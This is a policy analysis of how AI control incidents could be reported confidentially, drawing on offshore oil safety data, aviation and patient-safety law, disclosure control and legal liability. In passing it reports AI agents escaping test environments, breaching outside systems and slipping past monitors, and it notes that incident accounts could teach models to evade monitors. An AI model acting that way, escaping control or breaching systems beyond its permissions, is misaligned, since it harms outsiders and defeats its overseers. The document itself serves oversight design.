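Collia and Moreau's list of protected material includes the reports BTS receives and BTS's working papers, but not the records a company keeps for itself.

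### From a dropped wrench to a published total

Suppose a wrench falls from a drilling rig's tower onto an empty deck. No rule requires a report, but the oil company that operates the well and the contractor that owns the rig both record the incident in their own databases.

Each company has signed an agreement with BTS that sets out which kinds of event it will send, for which years and in what format, and what rights it keeps over its data. The company then uploads a file. BTS accepts whatever format the company already uses, which saves the company work but leaves BTS with records that don't match. For example, one company may have recorded a dropped wrench as a dropped object and another as a near miss.

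BTS analysts therefore map every record to common fields. They note whether the event had consequences, what kind of hazard it involved, where it happened, what people were doing, and which of 18 possible causes the company identified. They then merge records that describe the same event, so that they count the wrench incident only once.

A collector of AI safety data would also need to match reports, since a developer and an outside tester may both report the same incident. Matching depends on details such as dates and places, so the companies can't remove all identifying details before they submit.

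Statisticians and independent industry specialists analyse the combined data, and a team that includes employees of the participating companies reviews the results. These employees sign non-disclosure agreements and work in secure rooms. They can see their own company's records and the combined data, but not a rival's records.

A disclosure review board then checks whether readers could identify a company or a person, directly or indirectly. In the pilot, the review team also acted as this board, an arrangement BTS planned to change. BTS's confidentiality officer makes the final decision on release. According to *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program* (Collia and Pittman, 2018), the regulator, BSEE, receives no advance copy, so it learns the results when the public does.

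### Compulsory and voluntary reports

SafeOCS collects some reports that the law requires and others that companies choose to send.

| | Equipment failures | Near misses and other events |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Compulsory since 2016 | Voluntary |
| Participation | 18 of 25 Gulf operators reported well control failures in 2017 | 9 companies in the pilot, 22 committed by May 2022 |
| What BSEE receives | Date, company and reference number | Only what BTS publishes |
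| Public dashboard | Monthly updates as of August 2025 | No update since April 2023 |

A BSEE official quoted in Gentile (2016) described an early "lukewarm response" to the voluntary programme and said the industry still needed confidence that its reports would stay protected. CIPSEA already covered the reports, so the legal promise was not enough by itself. Companies also disliked the original design, which let individual workers file reports. They preferred to submit events after verifying the details.

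BTS began again in 2018 with nine companies: six operators, two drilling companies and one service company. They supplied data on 8,631 events from 2014 to 2017 and said that CIPSEA and a signed agreement addressed their legal concerns. Some caution remained, though, and Collia and Moreau ask participants to stop redacting information that would help analysts.

By May 2022, 22 companies had committed to take part in the voluntary programme, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). They included 16 operators with about 92% of the Gulf's oil and gas production in 2020. By comparison, 52 companies filed the performance data that BSEE requires for 2024 (BSEE, 2025). The voluntary programme also lacked an exposure measure, so nobody could turn its counts into rates.

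The programme still seems to be running. BTS's *About ISD* calls it ongoing but gives no current number of participants. NSF's *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Reporting*, an entry in a federal data catalogue, lists data up to 2024. In spring 2026, BTS invited comments on renewing SafeOCS's permission to collect data (BTS's *Latest Updates* (2026)).

Safety+Health's *BSEE unveils online dashboard to ‘help mitigate risks and save lives’* reports that a public dashboard opened in 2022 with nearly 12,000 events from 2018 to 2020. BTS last updated it in April 2023 and has paused updates because readers might be able to identify the companies that supplied the data. BTS hopes to reduce that risk by recruiting more companies.

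This is a discouraging precedent for AI, which has far fewer potential contributors. However, the dashboard lets readers filter events by type, subject and quarter, and some of these categories probably contain data from only one or two companies. Individual submissions would be easier to protect if only a single yearly total were published.

For the compulsory reports, BTS automatically emails BSEE the date, the company's name and a reference number (PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil Barriers Get Reporting Renewal* (2026)). The regulator can then confirm, without reading the report, that the company filed it. An AI regulator could use the same method to check that every developer had filed a yearly return.

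The data were incomplete even though reporting was mandatory and confidential. BTS compared the reports of failed safety valves with other sources, such as inspectors' records of violations. It estimated that companies had left out almost 35% of failures in 2019 and more than 41% in 2020.

The separation from the regulator may also not last. In 2022, BSEE proposed that operators send reports of well control failures only to BSEE, so that it would receive them sooner. Operators were still reporting to BTS in 2026, and PolicyRisk (2026) summarises a newer proposal under which they would not have to send BSEE a duplicate.

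### Working out a rival's figure

CIPSEA can stop an official from handing over a company's report, but it can't stop a reader from subtracting. Suppose three AI developers report their control incidents and the collector publishes only the total, 40. Developer A has already announced that it had 19. Developer B knows that it had 12 itself, so it can work out C's figure:

40 − 19 − 12 = 9

C can work out B's figure in the same way. A learns only that B and C had 21 between them, so it learns the least about its rivals even though it published its own figure. Its openness also let B and C learn each other's figures. A confidential scheme could therefore give members a reason to press each other not to publish, and the public would lose more from that than it gained from the scheme.

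In general, a member can calculate a rival's exact figure once all the other members have published theirs. With six developers, four would have to publish before the other two could work out each other's counts.

A member can sometimes closely estimate another member's count without any public figures. If five developers have 34, 3, 1, 1 and 1 incidents, the one with 3 can subtract its own count from the total of 40 to learn that the other four had 37. If it also knows which developer runs by far the most agents, it can guess that nearly all 37 belong to that developer. An estimate of 37 would be only 9% too high.

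Adding contributors helps only if others don't already know their figures. If three small developers joined A, B and C, and everyone knew the new developers had no incidents, B could still work out that C had 9. Correcting a published total can also reveal a contributor's figure. If D files late and the collector raises the total from 40 to 46, every reader learns that D had 6.

The same subtraction works on a published total of agent-hours, which are usually more sensitive than incident counts.

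### Ways to hide a company's figure

Statisticians use the term "statistical disclosure control" for methods of preventing this. The table shows how well the main methods would protect a yearly total if one developer has published its own count.

| Method | Three developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only with at least five contributors | No total appears | Protects exact figures |
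| Publish only if nobody exceeds 25% of the total | No total can ever appear | A total appears only when counts are fairly even |
| Round to the nearest 10 | Leaves a range of ten possible values | Protects fairly well |
| Add enough random noise to hide any one company | Total becomes useless | Only very large changes are visible |
| Publish two years late | Rivals learn old figures | Rivals learn little, and it is old |
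| Publish company figures without names | Members can identify every figure | Members can identify some figures |
| Use secure computation to find the total | Hides figures from the collector but not from rivals | Hides exact figures from both |

**Minimum numbers** are simple, but if the minimum is five and exactly five companies contribute, any one of them could stop publication by leaving. The minimum also has to apply to the number of companies, not just the number of events. BTS's dashboard replaces counts below five events with an asterisk, but a count of nine events from one company would still appear.

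**Dominance rules** withhold a total when one or a few contributors account for too much of it. With three contributors, at least one must account for a third or more, so the 25% limit from the old American antitrust guidance would block every total. With six, it would tend to block the total in years when one developer had many more incidents than the others, which is when outsiders would most want to see it. Large shares are common even in bigger groups. In 2017, four of the 18 reporting operators submitted 81.8% of the well control failures in SafeOCS but drilled only 32.7% of new wells. They may have had worse equipment or reported more diligently.

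**Rounding** loses little useful information. If the collector rounds to the nearest 10, a published total of 40 could mean anything from 35 to 44, and B can conclude only that C had between 4 and 13 incidents. A count of 40 typically varies by about 6 through chance alone, so a rounding error of up to 5 removes little detail that readers could have relied on. Rounding works badly for small totals, because four incidents would become zero and six would become ten.

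Adding **random noise** to a published figure can provide a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, that the figure reveals little about any one contributor. The amount of noise depends on what the collector wants to hide. At a commonly used strength (ε = 1), hiding whether a single incident occurred adds a typical error of about 1.4 to the total. That error is small enough to keep the total useful, but B could still estimate C's figure to within an incident or two. Hiding a whole company whose count could be anywhere from 0 to 20 adds a typical error of about 28, which is too large for a total of 40 to be useful.

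**Delaying publication** makes a developer's figure less useful to its rivals, though it doesn't hide the figure. But a two-year-old count, like a five-year average, would mostly describe AI models that are no longer in use.

**Blinded results**, which list each company's figure under a code instead of its name, protect less than a total does. If the collector lists 19, 12 and 9, B recognises A's public figure and its own, so the remaining one must be C's. With six developers, B would have four figures left to match with four companies, and a rough idea of the companies' sizes might be enough to do it. The collector could reshuffle the codes every year, but then readers couldn't follow one company's trend.

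**Secure computation** lets the developers calculate a total without showing anyone their individual figures. In a simple version, each pair of developers secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 50, A and C choose 20, and B and C choose 70:

- A sends 19 + 50 + 20 = 89
- B sends 12 − 50 + 70 = 32
- C sends 9 − 20 − 70 = −81

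The collector adds 89, 32 and −81 and gets 40, because the random numbers cancel. Real systems use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that each message reveals nothing by itself. A hacker who broke into the collector's systems would not find any company's count. More complex versions could divide total incidents by total agent-hours and reveal only the rate, keeping the industry's agent-hours secret.

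This doesn't prevent subtraction, since B still sees the 40. It also makes errors harder to find, because the collector can't question an odd figure, as IOGP's staff do, or merge two reports of the same incident. A statistical agency that sees the reports can do both. And if one developer drops out halfway, the random numbers no longer cancel. Secure computation is therefore most attractive if developers would otherwise refuse to submit anything.

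If only three developers contribute and one announces its own figure, no method of publishing an exact, current total can keep the other two figures secret. A rounded yearly total is probably the best compromise. With six developers, it would protect individual figures reasonably well unless one developer had most of the incidents.

### Accounts of what happened

Other developers learn more from written accounts of incidents than from totals, but written accounts are harder to publish safely. Collia and Moreau want companies to send SafeOCS fuller descriptions, investigation reports and photographs so that analysts can learn more from each event.

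Removing the company's name from a narrative hides the company much better in oil than in AI. An account of an overfilled distillation tower could come from any of about a hundred US refineries. An account of a model that submitted visa applications while practising on a copy of a form would identify Anthropic. The collector could hide the developer by also removing the form, the website and the kind of test, but readers would then have little to learn from.

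Publishing a narrative can be dangerous as well as embarrassing. If OpenAI had published details of the software flaw behind the Hugging Face breach before the flaw was fixed, attackers could have used them. An account of what a monitor missed could also help people evade similar monitors, and possibly help future models that train on the text do the same. A collector could send a restricted version to other developers at once and publish a fuller one after the problem is fixed, although some weaknesses in monitoring may take much longer to fix than a software flaw.

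A collector could also pool similar events. In January 2026, BTS published a special report on a type of valve that shuts off a well below the surface. It combined failures from 2017 to 2024 and examined how design, operating conditions and maintenance affected the valves. An AI collector could write a similar report on agents that escape from test environments. It would need several years of incidents to hide which developers were involved, but mistakes in setting up test environments may stay relevant for longer than the models involved.

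Advice is easier to release than details of the event that led to it. BTS can publish the preventive actions that SafeOCS specialists recommend because CIPSEA's protections do not cover those recommendations. A collector could advise developers to tell testing partners in writing which systems an agent may attack, without describing the break-in that prompted the advice, but readers would have to trust that the advice followed from the evidence.

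Independent researchers could check that evidence if the collector let them read the full narratives in a secure environment. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* describes such a system for British health records. Researchers who use it have to remove disclosure risks from their results before sharing them, for example by rounding, suppressing small numbers or combining sparse categories. Under similar rules, researchers could share counts of causes but often could not quote from an incident report.

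### The case for naming developers

*An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, from the British government's Government Analysis Function, warns that if protection leaves the published information with little or no use, there is little reason to collect it. A scheme with three contributors is close to that point. Its members can often identify each other's figures, so confidentiality would mainly keep information from customers, insurers and the public.

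Offshore companies are already named publicly. BSEE publishes spreadsheets of incidents that list the operator and the facility, as the National Academies point out, and posts many of the violations its inspectors find at each company. Companies have to report these incidents even if they don't want the publicity. The confidential valve reports were missing more than a third of failures, so confidentiality doesn't guarantee full reporting. But this doesn't show that naming companies improves reporting, because nobody has made a similar estimate for the named data.

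Named reports also make gaps easier to find, because outsiders can compare them with court records, news reports and victims' accounts. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy compared BSEE's data with data from a voluntary industry programme run by the Center for Offshore Safety and found that the programme had included only 3 of 12 occupational deaths in 2020–2024. The blog argues that voluntary reporting is rarely complete, partly because some companies worry about confidentiality.

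Naming contributors would be less of a change for AI developers than it was for many industries. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish incidents under their own names, and the organisations their agents broke into know what happened. Naming would reveal more about near misses, which outsiders seldom see. Developers might stop looking for near misses if each one they found added to a public total, and their near-miss counts are a poor basis for comparison anyway.

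A scheme could therefore treat the two kinds of event differently, as the offshore industry does. Developers would report under their own names any control incidents that affected outsiders, and would send reports of near misses and agent-hours to a statistical agency that published only rounded totals. Developers would then have a reason to classify doubtful events as near misses, so the agency would need to be able to check the classifications without passing the reports to a regulator.

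## Fear of liability and what protection would change

A statistical agency can keep a developer's submission from regulators, but the developer keeps its own records, which an opponent's lawyers can ask for. Suppose a developer reports in March that an agent escaped from a test environment, that its monitor missed the escape, and that engineers had known about the misconfiguration since January. Other developers could use the report to check their own environments. But if a second agent uses the same gap in June to enter a hospital's systems, the hospital's lawyers could use the report to prove that the developer knew of the danger. Hoefer observes that the details that make a report useful to engineers also make it useful to plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors.

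A bare count reveals much less, but "twelve control incidents" still tells a plaintiff that there are twelve files to ask for.

### How an opponent could use a report

In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A confidentiality agreement doesn't block a subpoena, so a trade association that collected incident reports might have to hand them over too. Federal evidence rules stop plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs to prove negligence, but many judges admit evidence of the investigation that led to the repairs.

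Staff knowledge is already an issue in court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a California hacking law that covers "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission. Another California law, in force since January 2026, stops developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

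A report can also lead to a regulatory investigation. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The office also sent questions to Anthropic (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million for a company with low revenue (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The investigation is weak evidence that reporting made OpenAI worse off, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and officials would probably have asked questions anyway.

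Criminal charges seem less likely, because the main federal hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. But the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes a lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly claim not to have known it was possible. On that view, every shared report makes it harder for any company in the industry to plead ignorance.

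The Justice Department gave companies some reassurance on 3 December with guidance that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, although wilful blindness can. Prosecutors may also treat early detection and self-reporting as strong evidence that a compliance programme works (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

Companies that sell shares to the public also risk being sued by investors. Anthropic filed a registration statement for a planned share offering in October 2026. If a registration statement is misleading about something important, investors can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For most other statements, they have to prove intent or recklessness. Silence alone is usually not fraud, but a warning that agents "could" exceed their limits may mislead investors if the company has already counted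 nine cases of it.

In 2018, Google found a software bug that had exposed users' data, and staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Investors sued because Alphabet had not disclosed the problem. An appeals court allowed the suit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Publishing incident counts could therefore reduce this kind of liability, while a confidential count might increase it by creating a figure that investors never saw.

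### What legal privilege covers

Companies often try to protect an investigation by putting a lawyer in charge. In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule covers material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. In *Upjohn* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company could withhold what its employees had told its lawyers, but opponents could still ask those employees what happened.

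Privilege is hard to keep if a company uses the report to learn. After the bank Capital One had a data breach in 2019, its outside lawyers hired a security firm to investigate. A judge ordered the bank to hand over the firm's report, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

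Lawyers have adapted to such rulings by having investigators write less. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who work on cyber incidents. They found that lawyers often restrict who can see an investigator's findings, keep recommendations out of the report, or ask for no written report at all. As a result, engineers who could prevent further breaches may never learn what caused the original one.

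Legal privilege would probably not cover a yearly incident report, because a developer would prepare it for safety purposes and send it to an outsider. Dependable protection would have to come from legislation.

### Forms of protection

| Protection | What it shields | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use in enforcement | The regulator can't use the report against the reporter | Civil suits, other agencies, evidence from elsewhere |
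| Reduced penalty for early reporting | Some or all of the fine | Civil suits, in which the report can be evidence |
| Privilege for the report | The report and the work done to prepare it | Original records and witnesses |
| Immunity for sharing | Claims that sharing the information was illegal | Claims about the incident itself |

CIPSEA, the law behind SafeOCS, bans the use of reports for enforcement and makes them privileged. None of the four protections gives immunity for the incident itself. Such immunity would remove much of the fear of liability, but an injured person would have nobody to sue.

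### US aviation's voluntary programmes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of sending their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the programme in 1976. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had committed no other in the previous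 five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to roughly 100,000 a year before the pandemic. Air traffic also grew, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes, so the increase overstates how much more willing people became to report. The figures still show that a protected scheme can attract reports for decades.

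The evidence that harm fell as a result is weaker. Deaths on US airlines fell sharply over the same decades, but airlines also adopted better engines, terrain warnings and training. Reports also prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011 and found that close encounters with helicopters there had triggered at least one collision-avoidance warning a month.

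Those protections are mainly for individuals. For companies, the FAA has a separate programme that replaces a fine with a letter of correction if an airline fixes a violation and disclosed it before the FAA discovered it. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft on nearly 60,000 flights without required checks for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure before anyone had confirmed that the danger was over, so the airline received the benefit of disclosing while it flew the planes on about 1,450 more flights before inspecting them. The FAA proposed a fine only in 2008, when two of its inspectors were taking the case to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

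### The patient safety law of 2005

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send a privileged account of an error to a certified patient safety organisation, which analyses it together with accounts from other hospitals. Plaintiffs can't obtain the account or use it as evidence, and a criminal court can do so only in narrow circumstances. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical records, which the patient can still obtain.

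The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. Reporting inside hospitals may also have improved. Among Medicare patients treated in October 2008, just before the first of these organisations opened, hospital staff reported about 14% of the cases of harm that reviewers found. In a similar review for October 2018, hospitals captured about half, though the two reviews measured reporting somewhat differently.

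Reviewers found that 27% of the 2008 patients had suffered harm, compared with 25% of the 2018 patients. There was no comparison group, so care might have become worse without privilege, but these figures give little reason to think that privilege by itself reduces harm.

Some hospitals also claimed that the privilege covered reports that state law already required. Kentucky's supreme court rejected such a claim in 2014, and Florida's did so in 2017. Federal guidance now excludes from the privilege any records that a hospital makes to meet an outside legal duty. An AI scheme would have the same dispute unless its law settled in advance whether the privilege covers reports that other laws require.

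### Protection for AI developers today

No current law combines these protections for AI control incidents. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the exemption does not stop the state from using them or plaintiffs from seeking them in discovery. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that share information about cyber threats and was due to expire on 11 December 2026 (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)).

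Under a March 2026 Justice Department policy on corporate crime in general, companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much less (Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026)). Some reports to other agencies may also count (Crowell's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026)). This could help a developer that fears prosecution, but most control incidents are probably not crimes, and the policy can't prevent a civil suit.

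In November, the White House task force discussed ways for critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. The same meeting covered standards for AI developers' incident reports, but Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) mentions easing the fear of legal consequences only for infrastructure companies.

The closest American model is the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. It bars plaintiffs from obtaining the compulsory reports or any document a company created solely to prepare one, though they can still obtain other records. Regulators also can't base an enforcement action solely on a report. Congress could extend those terms to control incidents.

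GovAI wants its safe harbour pilot to encourage candid, early reports. It also proposes independent investigations and preserved data, which would let investigators read old transcripts instead of depending on a developer's protected account. A pilot makes sense because the evidence from aviation and medicine is so mixed. Officials could compare how soon developers reported before and during the pilot, and let the protection lapse if it made no difference.

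### The case against protection

Protection can hide evidence from the people who need it. A patient has medical records that another doctor can review. The hospital in the earlier example has server logs showing what the agent did in June, but only the developer's records show that engineers had known about the gap since January. If the developer could make those records secret by attaching them to a report, the hospital might lose a justified claim.

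Protection can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a breach costs other people $10 million, the fine is $50 million, and an unreported breach has a 20% chance of discovery. Staying silent costs the developer $10 million on average:

0.20 × $50 million = $10 million

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can encourage companies to report their own violations without losing deterrence. It does this by charging those that report slightly less than the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent, given the chance of being caught. Full immunity would remove that charge and give developers less reason to prevent breaches. The case against full immunity is much weaker for near misses. Officials would rarely discover them, so even a small penalty could make silence cheaper than reporting, and nobody has suffered harm that needs compensation.

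Critics also object that companies would receive leniency for reports they already owed, but this would seldom be true in the United States. Merken and Scarcella find no broad duty there to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). In the EU, lawyers disagree even about the best-known case. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face breach reportable (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, 2026), while Hennis doubts it (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). A safe harbour limited to "voluntary" reports would leave a developer unsure whether it was protected, so the law should list the kinds of event for which reports are protected.

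Companies make some nominally voluntary disclosures only under pressure. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. Leniency in such a case would reward a company that disclosed only because it was caught.

### A design that keeps the evidence available

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy addresses several of these objections. A company that discovers a violation through its own systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it reports the violation within 21 days, before the agency or a plaintiff finds it, and then corrects it. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, and violations found through monitoring that the law already required. The agency can still recover the money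 the company saved by breaking the rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes similar conditions for AI safe harbours, including prompt disclosure, correction, and exclusions for serious or bad-faith cases.

Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations to the EPA and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Better-run companies may be more likely to disclose, so the policy may not have caused all the improvement. The result is still more encouraging than the hospital figures.

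Legal protection could follow the same split as confidentiality, between near misses and incidents that affect outsiders. Yearly counts and near-miss accounts would get a privilege like the one in the 2022 cyber law, and regulators could not use them for enforcement. Developers would have to preserve transcripts, engineers' messages and other original records. These would stay open to discovery, so an injured person could still obtain the evidence behind a privileged summary, though not the summary itself.

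For incidents that affected outsiders, a developer would get a reduced penalty instead of a privilege. To qualify, it would have to notify the victims promptly, fix the fault, and have an outsider confirm the fix. The Southwest case shows why outside confirmation is necessary. The first notice could be incomplete. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A developer would lose the reduction if it deliberately concealed the incident, or if the incident repeated a known fault that it had left unfixed.

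This design would not remove all fear of liability. Original records could still support a lawsuit, and a developer would still have to tell investors about anything that made its public statements misleading. An American law also would not bind the EU AI Office or a foreign court. A developer that operates worldwide would therefore still have its lawyers review each return, but they would have less to remove if the form collected mainly numbers and dates.

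## How competition distorts reports and how omissions are found

Even with full legal protection, a developer could lose business by reporting incidents. Suppose two developers have equally reliable agents. One searches all its old transcripts and finds twelve control incidents, while the other checks a small sample and finds two. A bank choosing between them would see twelve incidents for the first developer and two for the second, as would investors and regulators. Anthropic took a similar risk in 2026, when it found most of its known incidents by going back through old records.

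### When reporting less pays

Suppose two developers each earn $10 million a year from competing products. A thorough search for incidents lets a developer fix faults early, which is worth $3 million after the cost of the search. If only one developer searches, it publishes a longer list of incidents than its rival, and customers worth $5 million move to the rival. The table gives the two developers' yearly profits in millions of dollars. In the middle column, the profit of the developer that searches is listed first.

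| | Both search | Only one searches | Neither searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty and no credit | 13 and 13 | 8 and 15 | 10 and 10 |
| Duty to search, with an average fine of 3 for not searching | 13 and 13 | 8 and 12 | 7 and 7 |
| Credit for detection, which cuts the lost business to 2 | 13 and 13 | 11 and 12 | 10 and 10 |

In the first row, a developer whose rival searches earns $15 million by not searching and $13 million by searching. If the rival doesn't search, the figures are $10 million and $8 million. Each developer therefore earns $2 million more by not searching, whatever its rival does, so neither searches and each earns $10 million. They would each earn $13 million if both searched. The same thing happens whenever a developer loses more business from a longer list than it gains from fixing the faults.

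A duty to search helps only if developers expect someone to catch violations. The average fine of $3 million could represent a 25% chance of paying $12 million. If the chance were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the $2 million gain. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would barely affect these two developers unless the state could prove many violations.

A long list of incidents is less damaging to a developer if it gets credit for detecting them. Customers could give this credit if each incident count came with the developer's monitored hours and a note of how it found each incident. A developer that found eleven of its twelve incidents itself would then compare well with one that learned of both of its incidents from complaints. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists pricing risk for insurance policies among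 the uses of incident data, so insurers have a particular reason to look at these details.

These numbers are invented, and it isn't clear how much business a developer loses by publishing incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some voluntarily, so the loss can't be overwhelming. But they chose which incidents to publish and when. A shared count would put their totals side by side, which could strengthen the motive to omit incidents, especially those that nobody outside the company noticed.

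### What other industries leave out

Employers fail to report many injuries even when the law requires it. Norwegian employers must notify the labour inspectorate of every fatal accident at work. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) linked four official and insurance registers and found 246 deaths in land-based work from 2000 to 2003. The inspectorate had recorded 171 of them, or 70%, and its register was the most complete of the four.

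Minor injuries are easier to miss than serious ones. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, compared Sweden's official register for 2013 with an insurer's records. They estimated that both sources missed 3.4% of the injuries that put someone in hospital and 18.1% of those that needed no hospital or specialist care. The share missing from both sources was 22.6% among workers with the least secure jobs and incomes and 15.0% among those with standard jobs. Fear of losing work is a plausible reason for this difference, although the records don't show whether the worker or the employer failed to report.

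American figures vary even more. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a comparison of records in six states. The official survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept someone off work, the compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and both missed about 69,000. Estimates of the share of injuries missing from national figures range from 0% to 70%, according to *The work environment disability-adjusted life year for use with life cycle assessment*. A collector therefore can't correct every company's count by the same percentage.

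Bonuses can make under-reporting worse. Suppose 50 workers each get $500 if their site has no injuries in a quarter. A worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the group $25,000, so colleagues have a reason to discourage the report. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that 25% of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes in 2010. ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012) states that 22% rewarded low injury rates and 14% rewarded behaviour, such as reporting near misses.

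There is less evidence than one might expect that bonuses for low injury rates suppress reports. According to Claims Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012), GAO found little definitive research on the question, though some of the 50 experts and officials it interviewed thought these bonuses may discourage reporting. GAO also noted that the workplace safety regulator already barred them in one of its programmes, which exempts well-run employers from routine inspections. An AI developer could likewise reward staff for finding incidents and never for a low count.

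Offshore workers also describe pressure from managers. In a survey reported in Australian Unions' *Health and safety in the offshore oil and gas industry* (2026), one in four felt pressured not to report health and safety problems. Unions made similar complaints years earlier, after the regulator announced record lows for injuries and dangerous occurrences in a year when hours worked rose by about a third. Hunt's *Unions slam NOPSEMA safety report as unreliable* quotes a union spokesperson who had heard of incidents that companies never reported. Unions are a party to this dispute, but record lows in a much busier year are a good reason to check the figures.

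Norway has asked about this pressure for longer. Its survey of offshore workers includes the statements that they feel pressure not to report injuries or other incidents that might "mess up the statistics", and that people often dress up reports of accidents and dangerous situations. The table shows the average scores in Havtil's *Risikonivå utviklingstrekk 2025*, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

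| Statement | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure not to report | 2.11 | 2.12 | 2.33 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Reports often dressed up | 2.51 | 2.58 | 2.87 | 2.64 | 2.62 | 2.61 | 2.57 |

Pressure not to report peaked in 2017 and has eased in every survey since. In 2017, 69% of respondents had seen job cuts or dismissals in the past year, compared with 19% in 2013. This fits the Swedish finding about insecure workers, but doesn't prove that the cuts caused the pressure. The score for embellishing reports has improved less and is still slightly worse than in 2013, so workers seem more confident that colleagues can report an event than that the report will be accurate.

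The average doesn't show how many workers feel pressure. A score of 1.95 could mean that nearly everyone chose 2, or that about a quarter chose 5 and the rest chose 1. The average may also be too favourable, because Havtil found in 2023 that managers consistently rated safety conditions better than other employees did, and the 2025 results suggest that managers are also more likely to answer the survey.

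### Lowering the count without making agents safer

Suppose a developer's agents would cause 24 control incidents in a year. Its managers could reduce the reported number to three without improving the agents.

| Change | Incidents removed | Incidents left to report |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassify some as near misses or instructed actions | 6 | 18 |
| Call an incident "significant" only if it costs someone $10,000 | 8 | 10 |
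| Pay an outside firm to run the riskiest tests | 4 | 6 |
| Run half as many of the remaining tests | 3 | 3 |

**Reclassification** is familiar from injury records. In the United States, companies must record a cut closed with stitches but not one closed with adhesive strips, which counts as first aid. A company clinic that prefers strips can lower the recorded injury rate without preventing any cuts. An AI developer could similarly classify the false tip to the Philadelphia police as an instructed action. People who aren't responsible for the developer's total should decide such cases.

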